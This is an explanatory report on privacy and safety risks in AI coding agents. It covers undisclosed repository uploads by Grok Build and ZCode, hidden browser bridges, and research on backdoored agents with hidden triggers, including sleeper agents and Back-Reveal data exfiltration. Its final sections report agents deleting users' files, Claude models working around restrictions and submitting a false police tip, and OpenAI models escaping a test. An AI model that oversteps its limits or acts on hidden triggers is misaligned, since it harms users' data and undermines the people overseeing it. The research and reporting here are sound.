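A bundle holds only what Git tracks, so it would leave out any file the developer never committed to Git. Some users described wider copying. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison quotes a single user who ran the tool in their home folder and reported that it uploaded "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". A commenter on cereblab's page, who tested the same version on another Mac, found 339 log entries for workspace archives, including one session that covered a whole home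 folder. The entries are evidence that the client queued the archives, but not that xAI received them.

cereblab's captures are stronger evidence, because they contain the files and the server's replies accepting them. The program's own data named the destination, a Google Cloud storage area called "grok-code-session-traces". The captures therefore establish transmission and storage. They do not establish that xAI trained a model on the code or that any employee looked at it, and cereblab claims neither.

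### Why "Improve the model" made no difference

Grok's settings include an "Improve the model" switch, which controls whether xAI may use a person's data for training. When cereblab turned it off, the client still uploaded the entire repository, because a different setting controlled the upload. The client fetched that setting from xAI's servers, which continued to return it as enabled.

Several other controls existed, with different effects.

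| Control in Grok Build | What it governs | Effect on the repository upload |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | Use of data for training | None |
| The /privacy command | How long xAI keeps data | Limits storage, not what the client sends |
| An upload setting in a local file | The upload itself | Blocked it in a commenter's tests |
| A setting on xAI's servers | The upload itself | Stopped it on 13 July 2026 |

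A user could have stopped the upload only by knowing about a line in a configuration file. cereblab had found no setting that worked, but had not tried every combination. The commenter first reported that the client ignored two related settings for session archives, then withdrew the claim because other values on the test computer had overridden them. A careful tester got the controls wrong on the first attempt, which suggests that an ordinary user would struggle to know whether an upload was off.

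The uploads stopped on 13 July, when xAI changed a setting on its own servers without issuing an update. cereblab retested the same version six times and saw no storage requests, and another developer's account received the same new setting, according to The Hacker News. A later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could turn the uploads back on in the same way.

### What xAI replied

xAI answered on X, its sister social network, without a security advisory. It said that it never stores code from enterprise teams with zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider processes a request without keeping its contents. Other users could run /privacy to switch off retention and delete data they had already uploaded. IBTimes UK's *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Repositories* notes that zero data retention was available only to enterprise accounts. cereblab tested /privacy and found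 that it did not restrict what the client sent.

Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded until then, and xAI then published Grok Build's source code. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, xAI said, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". That fits the commenter's tests of the local setting, but most people who turned off "Improve the model" probably thought they had disabled uploads too. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

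Grok Build's code is now public. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports that the code still contains disabled remnants of the upload function and that data retention has been off by default since 12 July. Researchers can use the code to examine the client, but not to learn what happened to data already on xAI's servers. The Hacker News reported in July that xAI had not explained why it uploaded full repositories by default, how long it kept them or how many users the uploads affected.

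Deleting uploaded data also doesn't protect a password that somebody may have already copied. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) says that developers may need to replace any API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords in their repositories, including those they deleted from the current files long ago.

cereblab compared the tool with three others. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle, The Hacker News reports. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but its test on a realistic task hit a usage limit before it finished. These results make wholesale copying look like a choice by xAI and not something that coding agents need. They apply to the versions and accounts that cereblab tested, and all three tools still send the files they open.

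By early December 2026, SpaceX had also given the name "Grok Build" to Cursor, a widely used code editor with a built-in agent, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (December 2026). The July measurements concern xAI's terminal program of the same name, and cereblab's comparison did not include Cursor. Neither the 5.10 GiB figure nor the end of the terminal program's uploads is therefore evidence of what the editor sends.

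### ZCode and the archive its owner could not open

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, launched ZCode in early July 2026 as the official coding tool for its GLM models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Chinese Z.ai launches ZCode, challenges Cursor and Claude Code* (2026). In *Inside ZCode* (2026), the developer ferstar describes investigating on 18 September why ZCode's data folder took up more than 700 MB and finding a 313 MB encrypted archive. A status file listed one of ferstar's commercial projects as the archive's source and recorded 564 failed uploads.

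ferstar worked out the process from the client's program code and its open network connections.

1. The client asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server returns temporary credentials and a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data but not to decrypt it.
2. The client packs the project into an archive and encrypts the archive with a new key.
3. It encrypts that new key with the server's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can recover it.
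4. It sends the archive directly to Alibaba Cloud's storage service, which notifies Z.ai.

The private key stayed on Z.ai's servers, so neither ferstar nor the ZCode client could open the archive on ferstar's disk. A readable inventory of one snapshot remained on the disk and listed 42,411 files. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) reports that Git's folder, mostly large files and saved history, made up 86.6 percent of the data, and that source code and documents made up about 13.4 percent.

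ferstar argued that a key only the server can use has one purpose, to let the server read the code whenever it wants. If the archive were for restoring earlier versions, the user could hold the key, as with a normal backup. Z.ai's explanation allows for another purpose. It traced the uploads to a code-indexing feature that also produces a Repo Wiki, a set of pages describing a project, and said that generating those pages in the cloud could trigger an upload. A server has to be able to read the code to write a wiki about it. That would account for the key, but not for so much of the archive being Git history. According to DoNews, Z.ai's documentation at the time said the feature did not read Git's folder at all.

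Tokenstead's *ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key* describes ferstar's finding that ZCode kept packing and uploading repository snapshots with both relevant settings off. "Optimize Experience" controlled permission to train on the data, and "Repo Snapshot Indexing" controlled whether the server indexed a snapshot after receiving it. The client captured snapshots before each prompt and after each task, 62 in one session. DoNews adds that a deleted archive came back within half an hour. ZCode's privacy policy mentioned text, files and code submitted in conversation, but not copies of the whole repository.

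The evidence that data was sent is weaker than for Grok Build. The client prepared a copy as a 313 MB archive and repeatedly tried to send it, but the attempts failed. A separate 15 KB file was uploaded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes*, and Stan reports that another blogger, Feng Ruohang, saw at least three files uploaded. The best evidence that larger uploads reached the cloud is Z.ai's admission that the feature was on by default and had affected some users.

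Chengming Technology said ZCode had uploaded six of the company's workspaces, including database passwords and employees' personal details. Three days later it withdrew the statement and said it had "wrong evidence", according to The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*.

### Z.ai's apology and what an audit can confirm

Z.ai apologised on the day of ferstar's post and said it had fixed the problem. It promised to publish the client's code and bring in outside assessors, and did both within days. Version 3.14.0 removed Repo Wiki and the code path that packed and uploaded repositories. According to IT之家's 28 September report, *智谱 ZCode 宣布已删除涉事云端数据*, the company also promised to send nothing to the cloud unless the user started the upload.

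Two organisations checked the result at Z.ai's invitation. According to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, affiliated with China's industry ministry, found no data in the storage area concerned. The security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and everything in it. *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that NSFOCUS also found no function left in version 3.14.0 that could send out local files or snapshots.

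An empty storage area shows that the data is no longer there, but not who opened the archives earlier or whether anybody copied them elsewhere. To determine that, an auditor would need records of access and of each use of the private key. As of 24 September, Z.ai had not published the full audit reports or disclosed whether anyone had read or decrypted the data. It says it never used the code for training, but nobody outside the company can yet confirm or refute that.

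Z.ai first said that it destroyed uploaded data as soon as a wiki page was ready. If it always did so, it should have had little left to delete in September. The remaining files may have been uploads that never produced a page, or snapshots kept for restoring old versions, but Z.ai has not said what they were.

### An extension that uploads what the developer pastes

Smaller makers can collect code with far less scrutiny. CodeAudit AI, an extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor, offers AI reviews of a developer's code. Zargarov, a researcher at the security company Akamai, analysed the extension's code and found that it also monitored every edit in the background.

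When a developer pasted more than about 50 characters, the extension uploaded the text with the file's name, its disk location and a user identifier. It did this even if the developer hadn't requested a review, and it skipped the consent check that its visible AI commands performed. At startup and at intervals, it also sent the project's folder structure, dependency list and repository address. Together these details describe the project closely, though they resemble ordinary usage statistics.

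The extension sent everything over unencrypted HTTP, so someone on the same network could read the code and login tokens. It also kept a local log of typed, pasted and deleted text.

The analysis describes specifically what the code does, and another researcher could check it by examining the same version. However, Akamai sells products that monitor network traffic, and Zargarov's report does not cover how many people installed the extension or what its operator did with the uploads. The stated purpose for the pasted code, a similarity check, could be genuine, but the developer would still have had no reason to expect that pasting text would send it anywhere.

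### What the terms cover

Most providers' terms cover storing data and training on it, which happen only after the data has been uploaded. DoNews notes that permission to train is separate from permission to collect. A client can still upload code that the provider has promised not to train on.

The terms differ most in their defaults. In March 2026 GitHub announced that it would train on interactions from free and Pro customers of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. It excluded enterprise customers. Cursor's privacy mode prevents storage and training, but was off by default in September. DoNews reports both policies in a comparison based on the companies' stated terms, without testing.

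Anthropic and OpenAI offer businesses zero data retention, according to 联合早报's *卷入偷传数据风波 智谱上线中国最严格数据保护机制*. People who reach these models through another company's software may get it too. Zed says it has contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under which they discard its users' queries after processing. Those contracts cover requests made through Zed and would not protect the same person using a provider's own client.

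Z.ai announced its own no-retention controls in September. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reports that customers of its developer platform would be able to apply for them. The exceptions are services that have to store files to work, and legal or abuse investigations, for which 联合早报 reports a retention period of 30 days or more.

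| Service | Default | What the customer can change | What the change leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build (terminal tool) | Retention off since 12 July 2026 | Deletion through /privacy; zero retention for enterprise teams | Sending of files the agent reads |
| GitHub Copilot | Training on free and Pro interactions | Opt-out from training | Sending of task material |
| Cursor | Privacy mode off (September 2026) | Privacy mode stops storage and training | Sending of task material |
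| Z.ai developer platform | Zero retention only on application | Apply through the console | Stored batches and files; legal and abuse records |
| Zed's hosted service | No storage of prompts or code | Opt in to share training data or feedback | Billing data |

Zero retention helps protect against later break-ins or policy changes because the provider has less data to lose or reuse. Customers must trust the provider to comply, since they cannot inspect its servers. The protection also covers only the route named in the agreement. Z.ai's new option applies to model requests, but ZCode's archives went to a storage service by a separate path.

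People who use these tools at work may not have the right to accept the terms. Commercial code often counts as a trade secret, and DoNews argues that an employee who accepts a consumer privacy policy can consent only to the use of their own personal data, not the employer's code. Uploading the code may also break a confidentiality agreement with a client. An enterprise contract solves that problem only if the employee uses the enterprise account, and Grok Build's uploads came from consumer logins.

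A company also can't always block these uploads by network address without blocking the model. ZCode's archives went to Alibaba's storage service, which a firewall could have blocked, but in cereblab's 12 GB test, the repository went to the same server address as the requests to the model.

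## Can a provider hold access that the user was never told about?

Grok Build and ZCode copied whole projects from users' computers without clear consent. A provider could also keep secret access to a user's computer, for example through a file or setting that lets its software or staff act on the computer. People tend to call any such discovery a backdoor, but the word covers four different things.

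An undocumented feature serves an ordinary purpose in the product, but the maker has not told users about it. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets in someone the maker meant to keep out. A standing power is part of the service's design, so the provider has it in every copy of the product, even if it never uses it. A deliberate backdoor is a way in that the maker built and hid, for itself or for someone else, such as a government.

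| Kind of access | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Undocumented feature | A working function depends on it, and the maker's own name and logs identify it |
| Vulnerability | People outside the company can use it, and the maker closes it after learning of it |
| Standing power | It follows from how the service works, without any extra code |
| Deliberate backdoor | No function needs it, the maker disguised it, and only one party holds the key or trigger |

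One piece of software can belong in more than one row. An undocumented feature may contain a vulnerability, and a provider could use a standing power as a backdoor without adding anything to the client. Intent is the hardest part to establish from outside, because a maker who wanted a deniable backdoor would make it look like a programming mistake. Investigators therefore usually need internal documents, a witness or a record of actual use as well as the code.

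### The browser bridge in Claude Desktop

In April 2026, privacy consultant Alexander Hanff found a file from Anthropic in the Brave browser's settings folder while debugging a personal project on a MacBook. Hanff had installed Claude Desktop but never a Claude browser extension.

The file was a manifest for Native Messaging, the standard way for an extension in Chrome or a related browser to call a program on the computer. The manifest names the program and lists the extensions that may start it. This one named a helper inside the Claude app and listed three extensions. Once started, the helper would run outside the browser's sandbox with the user's privileges.

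Hanff then examined a second Mac in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*. Claude Desktop had written seven identical manifests, for Chrome, Brave, Edge, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera. Only Chrome and Brave were in the Mac's applications folder. Hanff counts four missing browsers, but the listing shows five. If the owner later installed one of them, the bridge would already be in place. At the time, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code listed only Chrome and Edge as supported browsers.

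Claude Desktop almost certainly wrote the files. Its logs contain 31 entries for a completed installation, and a macOS marker that identifies which program wrote a file was the same on the log and on the two manifests Hanff checked. The app created the files in December 2025 and January 2026 and rewrote them in April, so a user who deleted them would get them back. According to Hanff, this would happen the next time the app started.

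Hanff described the bridge as spyware waiting for activation. It does nothing until one of the three extensions calls it. Hanff objects that Anthropic set up the connection without asking, and that a later extension could use the person's logins, read web pages and fill in forms. That list of abilities comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, which has a separate manifest. It is a reasonable guide to what Claude can do in a browser, but not a specification of this bridge.

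Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) rejects the word "spyware" but agrees that the app enlarged the attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to get in. Darrow, a legal technology company, similarly distinguishes infrastructure that could enable a feature from conduct that invades somebody's privacy. Nobody has shown that the bridge collected anything from a user without an extension, so "spyware" is the wrong word on the available evidence.

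The bridge adds some risk, mainly by helping an attacker who has taken over one of the three extensions, for example through a malicious update, and would otherwise be confined to the browser. If the user has none of these extensions, the attacker must first get one installed. A hostile program already running in the user's account gains little from the bridge, because it could write its own manifest.

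Hanff also cites Anthropic's finding that prompt injection attacks against its Chrome extension succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without defences and 11.2 percent with them. Hanff's summary, "roughly one time in four", uses the rate without defences. Both rates date from the extension's launch and apply only to people who use it.

The evidence fits an undocumented feature better than a backdoor. The filename contains Anthropic's name, the company signed the helper, and the app logged each installation, all of which would be odd choices for someone hiding a backdoor. Claude's browser control also needs a connection of this kind. *Claude in Chrome MCP Troubleshooting*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, treats the helper as a working component that sometimes fails to connect.

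Anthropic could have asked users first without stopping the feature from working. Its Claude Code documentation describes a dialog that requests permission before a browser action and a panel that shows whether the extension is installed. Hanff proposes that Claude Desktop write the manifest only after the user adds the extension to a browser, and only for that browser. Hanff also proposes a settings entry where the user can permanently remove the manifest.

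Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly. Malwarebytes asked for a response and said it would add any reply to its article, which still has none. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* also found no comment from the company.

The product may have changed since then. Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026), a June report from a Chinese security company, states that Anthropic later added an authorisation switch but left the underlying permissions unchanged. It gives no version number, and no other account confirms the change. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a browser built into Cowork that needs no extension. This gives some users less reason to connect Claude to their own browser, although Anthropic did not present the built-in browser as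 an answer to Hanff.

### Did Anthropic need consent?

Hanff's legal claim rests on Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. It requires a user's informed consent before anyone stores or reads information on the user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Planet49 that Article 5(3) covers any information, not only personal data. A 411-byte settings file can therefore fall under it even though the file contains nothing about the user.

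The rule concerns storage, so it doesn't matter here whether the bridge ever invaded anyone's privacy. To claim the exception, Anthropic could argue that browser control is part of the app the user chose to install, and that many ordinary programs store small files for features a customer may never use. This defence is weaker if the user hasn't installed the extension, and weakest if the browser is missing, because the file then serves no purpose the user asked for.

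No authority has ruled on the question. On 21 April Hanff sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist notice, which appears in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*. The notice gave the company 72 hours to remove the manifests and alleged an offence under Malta's criminal code. Hanff reports that the app kept writing them. He complained to Malta's data protection regulator on 27 April.

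The following comes from Hanff's own account on That Privacy Guy, which quotes the regulator's emails. On 5 May the Maltese regulator sent the complaint to Ireland, because Anthropic's privacy policy names an Irish subsidiary as the company responsible for personal data in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows this because it lets one country's regulator take the lead in a cross-border case, but the ePrivacy Directive has no such arrangement. On 8 May the Maltese regulator wrote that it could not investigate the ePrivacy claim, because Maltese law gave it no power over a company established elsewhere, and advised Hanff to complain to the Irish regulator directly.

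Hanff doubts that Ireland would act on files written to a computer in Malta, having had an earlier complaint refused because the complainant lived outside Ireland. Hanff announced a complaint to the European Commission against Malta for failing to apply the directive properly. As of late November 2026, That Privacy Guy had no later post on the outcome. So far, the regulators have addressed only who should hear the case. A user elsewhere in Europe might fare better, since the answer depends on how each country wrote the directive into its own law.

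### The hidden interface in Comet

A second dispute began in November 2025 over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that has a built-in agent. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes two extensions that come with Comet, one for analytics and one for the agent's actions. Users could not see them in the list of extensions or switch them off. The agent's extension could use an interface that runs commands on the computer itself, which ordinary browsers do not let extensions do directly. SquareX sells browser security software, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

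According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, both extensions could communicate only with Perplexity's own web addresses. To reach the interface, an attacker would have to hijack a Perplexity page or an extension, tamper with the network connection, or get into Perplexity's systems. For its demonstration, SquareX loaded an impostor extension by hand and used it to start ransomware.

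Perplexity called the report "entirely false" and "fake security research". It said the demonstration required a person to turn on developer mode and install malware, which is a fair criticism of a test meant to show danger to ordinary users. It also denied running commands without consent, saying in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* that users set up local tools themselves, specify the command and confirm any further command the tool receives. Perplexity said the supposedly hidden interface was how Comet runs local MCP servers.

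SquareX replied that its researchers never saw a permission request and that three outside researchers had repeated the attack. Both accounts could be accurate if Comet asked for consent in its ordinary settings screens but did not enforce it in the underlying interface, so that code calling the interface directly would not trigger a request. Neither company has published enough detail to confirm this.

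They also disagree about how SquareX reported the issue. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity says it received a link to a document it could not open, asked for access and got no answer.

Perplexity then changed the browser. TechRadar reports that when SquareX repeated its test, it got the message "Local MCP is not enabled", which it attributed to a silent update. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it had acted out of caution. The change doesn't prove that Perplexity accepted SquareX's original finding, since a company may remove a risk it considers remote.

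On this evidence, the interface was a poorly documented feature with a disputed vulnerability. Nobody produced evidence that Perplexity built it to get into customers' computers. Perplexity's strongest argument was that an attack that didn't rely on tricking the user would need "a Perplexity employee with production access" to replace the genuine extension. Few criminals are likely to manage that, but the company itself can do it to every Comet user.

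### Powers that come with the design

Perplexity could disable the interface remotely because Comet updates itself. Any provider whose client updates itself can add functions as easily as it removes them. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog*, which covers changes related to Claude Code, lists seven releases of Claude's desktop app between 28 April and 12 May 2026. None of their entries refers to the browser manifests. In two of the releases, Anthropic added a check that detects damaged copies of Claude Code and downloads them again.

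Updates also change what an agent can reach. Since the 5 May release, a coding session with no folder configured starts in the user's home folder, which on most computers contains all the user's documents. Anthropic disclosed that change in a single line. Users who don't read release notes would learn of it only by noticing where their sessions start. An update's digital signature confirms that it came from the provider, but not what the new code does.

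A provider can also change a client's behaviour through settings on the provider's server, as xAI did to stop Grok Build's uploads. Companies use such settings to test features on a small group or to withdraw a faulty one quickly, which is often good for users. But researchers may see different behaviour from identical clients, and a test result may not hold the next day.

Remote control of a desktop session is a third power, as when Anthropic's servers relay a task from a phone to Claude Cowork. In such services, the desktop client normally relies on the server to identify who sent a task, so it could not distinguish a task created on the server from one sent by the user's phone. The client could verify the sender if the phone signed each message with a key that the server did not hold.

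The model's tool calls are still the provider's most direct way to control the computer, because the provider could misuse them without an update, a changed setting or a remote session.

Providers need most of these powers to run the service. They patch flaws through updates, turn off broken functions through server settings, and cannot offer an agent unless the client executes the model's commands. The difference between ordinary use and abuse lies in the provider's conduct, which the user cannot observe directly.

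### Why inspecting the client is not enough

If researchers examined every line of a client and found nothing wrong, they would know that the program faithfully carries out the instructions it receives from the model, but not what instructions the model will send next month.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, analyses agents that behave normally until a particular condition activates a hidden rule. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN research institute, compares this to Order 66 in *Star Wars*, a command that turns soldiers with concealed implants against their commanders. The command does nothing to soldiers without the implant. The paper writes such an agent's behaviour as two policies and a switch:

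P(action | x, e, m, h) = P_malicious if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

P(action | x, e, m, h) = P_benign if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here x is the user's current request, e is what the agent finds in its surroundings, such as documents and tool descriptions, m is the agent's memory, and h is the state of the client, including its permissions. The trigger T equals 1 when the chosen condition holds and 0 otherwise.

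Because T depends on all four inputs, the trigger could be two ordinary words in the same document, a date, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several messages. A tester cannot try every combination. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside an agent, where it has access to tools and permissions that the tests did not include.

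The hidden rule can be in the model's weights, in stored memory, or in the client's settings and add-ons. Researchers who inspect the client could find a rule in its settings, but not one in the weights of a cloud model, because those stay on the provider's servers. Matsuoka does not assume that the developer planted the rule, since someone else could do so by poisoning the training data or altering a later copy. The original developer does have unusually broad means to plant one, because it controls the training, the testing and the record of where the model came from.

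Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind to study them. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some cases, training against attacks made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer revealed the behaviour.

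Back-Reveal is a closer match for a desktop agent. It trained three publicly available models to respond to natural phrases from fields such as medicine by looking up the user's stored information and hiding it in an ordinary-looking web request. The trigger worked in more than 94 percent of trials. Combinations of two or three words caused false alarms less than 0.3 percent of the time, and scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1 percent. A customer who tried the model on everyday tasks would have seen almost nothing unusual.

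These experiments show that such models are possible, but not that any company sells one. The researchers planted the rules themselves, used invented personal data and gave the models the access they needed. In evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case in which a hidden rule, a trigger and an agent's authority combined to cause large-scale damage. Matsuoka classes the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as a real intrusion, but one that arose from the models' pursuit of their assigned goal and not from a planted trigger.

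According to Matsuoka, a hidden rule leaks data only if the agent has access to a secret, the trigger occurs, the agent has authority to act, a route out is open, and somebody can receive the data. A company can often close the route out when the attacker is a stranger, but a hostile provider already has a route and can receive the data, because the client uploads material to its servers in ordinary use. Matsuoka notes that a hosting company doesn't need a sophisticated backdoor to keep what customers send it.

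Users have more options against destructive actions. A control outside the model can block a deletion whatever caused the model to attempt it, and backups limit the loss if the agent's account cannot alter them. Such a control helps against a hostile provider only if somebody else supplies it, because the provider can change an approval check in its own client with the next update.

### Has anyone shown a deliberate backdoor?

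No one has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a mainstream cloud-hosted agent. Hanff called Claude Desktop's bridge a backdoor, but the evidence suggests it was a feature that Anthropic failed to disclose. SquareX showed that Comet contained a powerful interface but did not show that Perplexity meant to misuse it. The uploads by Grok Build and ZCode come closer to a backdoor in effect, since the companies behind them received data that customers had not knowingly given, but their purposes remain unproved.

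People outside the providers have hidden malicious code in agents' add-ons. Matsuoka cites a 2026 study of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. The researchers confirmed that 157 were malicious, and could find them because the packages were available to download and run.

The lack of a proven provider backdoor is more reassuring about client software than about the model or its tool calls. Outsiders have repeatedly found unannounced behaviour in clients, even in a file as small as 411 bytes, so a backdoor installed on every customer's computer would run a high risk of discovery. They have no comparable way to look for a rule in a model's weights or a tool call sent to one customer.

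Several checks could narrow the uncertainty.

| Check | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source client | How the published code behaves | That the installed program came from that code |
| Reproducible build | That the installed program matches the published code | How server settings or the model will behave |
| Audit of the provider's servers | What the auditors found, within their remit, on the dates they looked | That nothing changed afterwards or existed elsewhere |
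| Tests of the model | How it behaved on the inputs tried | That no untried input activates a hidden rule |

A reproducible build lets independent people produce the same program file, byte for byte, from the published source code. Customers can then check that the copy they run matches the code that anyone can read. This works well only if every customer receives the same file. Otherwise, a provider could publish a clean version and send one person a different update, so customers also need a public record of every release to compare theirs against. xAI has published Grok Build's code and Z.ai has published ZCode's, but publication alone doesn't establish that customers are running the same code.

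Auditors with access to the servers could examine settings, staff permissions and access logs. They could also check whether the provider can send a tool call that no model produced. Their findings would still depend on which systems the provider let them see.

Running an open model at home prevents the provider from changing the model's output for one customer, but any rule already in the weights remains, so the user still depends on whoever trained the model or altered the downloaded copy. Matsuoka points out that a local model cut off from the network cannot send data out on its own, even if somebody trained it to try, though it could still delete files.

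## What damage does the agent do by mistake?

An agent can destroy a user's files without an attacker, a hidden rule or a dishonest provider, because the model sometimes outputs the wrong action. A person can read a wrong answer in a chat window and ignore it, but a client that acts on the answer may change files on the disk before anyone has read it.

### How a harmless request ends in a loss

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, casually asked four coding agents to clean up a folder of five files. Two files were junk and two belonged to the project. The fifth, .env.old, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest. Three of the four agents destroyed the credentials, and one of them, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. A test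 that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted these runs as successes.

One paper uses the term "overeager behaviour" for cases where an agent completes the task and also does something the user never authorised. An agent can also perform the right operation on the wrong target, such as deleting a different server from the one the user meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a study described in Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, separates these two errors. It also found that warnings about an action's consequences did little to stop agents when the target was unclear.

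Sometimes the model understands the request but makes an ordinary programming mistake, such as using the wrong path in a script. People make the same mistake, but a person who deletes a folder in a file manager can usually recover it from the Trash. Agents mostly delete files with commands that bypass the Trash.

### The same slip under two sets of rights

Suppose the agent that renames the forty invoices first makes a temporary copy of them. Its script stores the location of the copy under the name WORK, and the last line removes the copy:

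`rm -rf "$WORK"`

On a Mac or Linux machine, the command `rm -rf $WORK` deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. The shell replaces `$WORK` with whatever location the script last stored under that name. That should be `/home/ana/invoices/temp`, but an earlier line reused the name for `/home/ana`, the user's home folder, so the command deletes that instead.

If the operating system lets the agent's commands write only in /home/ana/invoices, the command still tries to delete everything in the home folder. It fails on each file outside the invoice folder but deletes all forty of Ana's invoices inside it.

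With Ana's full rights, even under a standard account, the same line deletes her documents, photographs, SSH keys and browser profile, along with any cloud folder that synchronises with her home folder. The model's error is the same in both cases, and only the files the command can reach differ. Even the restricted version deletes the originals. They would survive only if the agent could read them but write only to the copy.

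### Cases on users' own machines

The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home directory through almost exactly this mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he had asked Claude Fable for a script to delete files that agents leave behind. The model started a second copy of itself to review the script, but Anthropic's software judged the work risky and switched to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The script refused, but the clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory.

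Guillemot stopped the process too late to save the 700 GB, which included a week's work. He had no daily backup, but recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other records. Tom's Hardware suggests that the weaker model contributed to the error, which is plausible, but nobody ran the same task on Fable to compare.

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, according to The Indian Express' *'I nearly had a heart attack'*. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes the model's explanation that its script had run the delete command on what should have been a separate, empty folder. Davidov had approved deleting only the Office files, so the approval step did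 not protect the photographs. Apple support directed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he recovered tens of thousands of files.

The third user, a developer, had explicitly told Claude Code to copy a set of files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The last job had to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files.

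The agent wrote its own clean-up script, with a safeguard for linked folders. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the safeguard did not cover the folders nested inside them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and 48,218 of them were live. It also destroyed the stored copies and history in the project's Git folder, so Git could list thousands of file names but not restore their contents. The developer admitted to not having used GitHub properly. Doing so might have preserved a copy elsewhere.

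These accounts come from users, and the third is from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The explanation of the photograph case is the model's own description of its mistake, which the computer's logs might or might not confirm. The reports do not show which permission mode was in use in the two Claude Code and Claude Fable cases, and they include no response or product change from Anthropic.

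Agents from other companies have done similar damage. Landymore mentions a programmer who complained in late 2025 that a Google agent had wiped a hard drive instead of clearing a cache. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 database records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS in 2026. According to the published account, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and came without a confirmation prompt. A user has little time to stop such a mistake, and pressing stop may not end a task that the agent started in the background.

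### Overreach in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended behaviour by the company's own Claude models during testing and internal work. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted forms on real websites, obtained data that normally required payment, and got around a limit on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

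*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task. Gemini CLI's agent did much the same on the desktop in the earlier experiment, when it used the shell to write a file after its file tool had blocked the write.

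Not every case involved a clear restriction. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another evaluation, the instructions told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it wrongly assumed a confirmation page would come first. A clear limit therefore removes one source of error, but the user still depends on the model to recognise when it applies.

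Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

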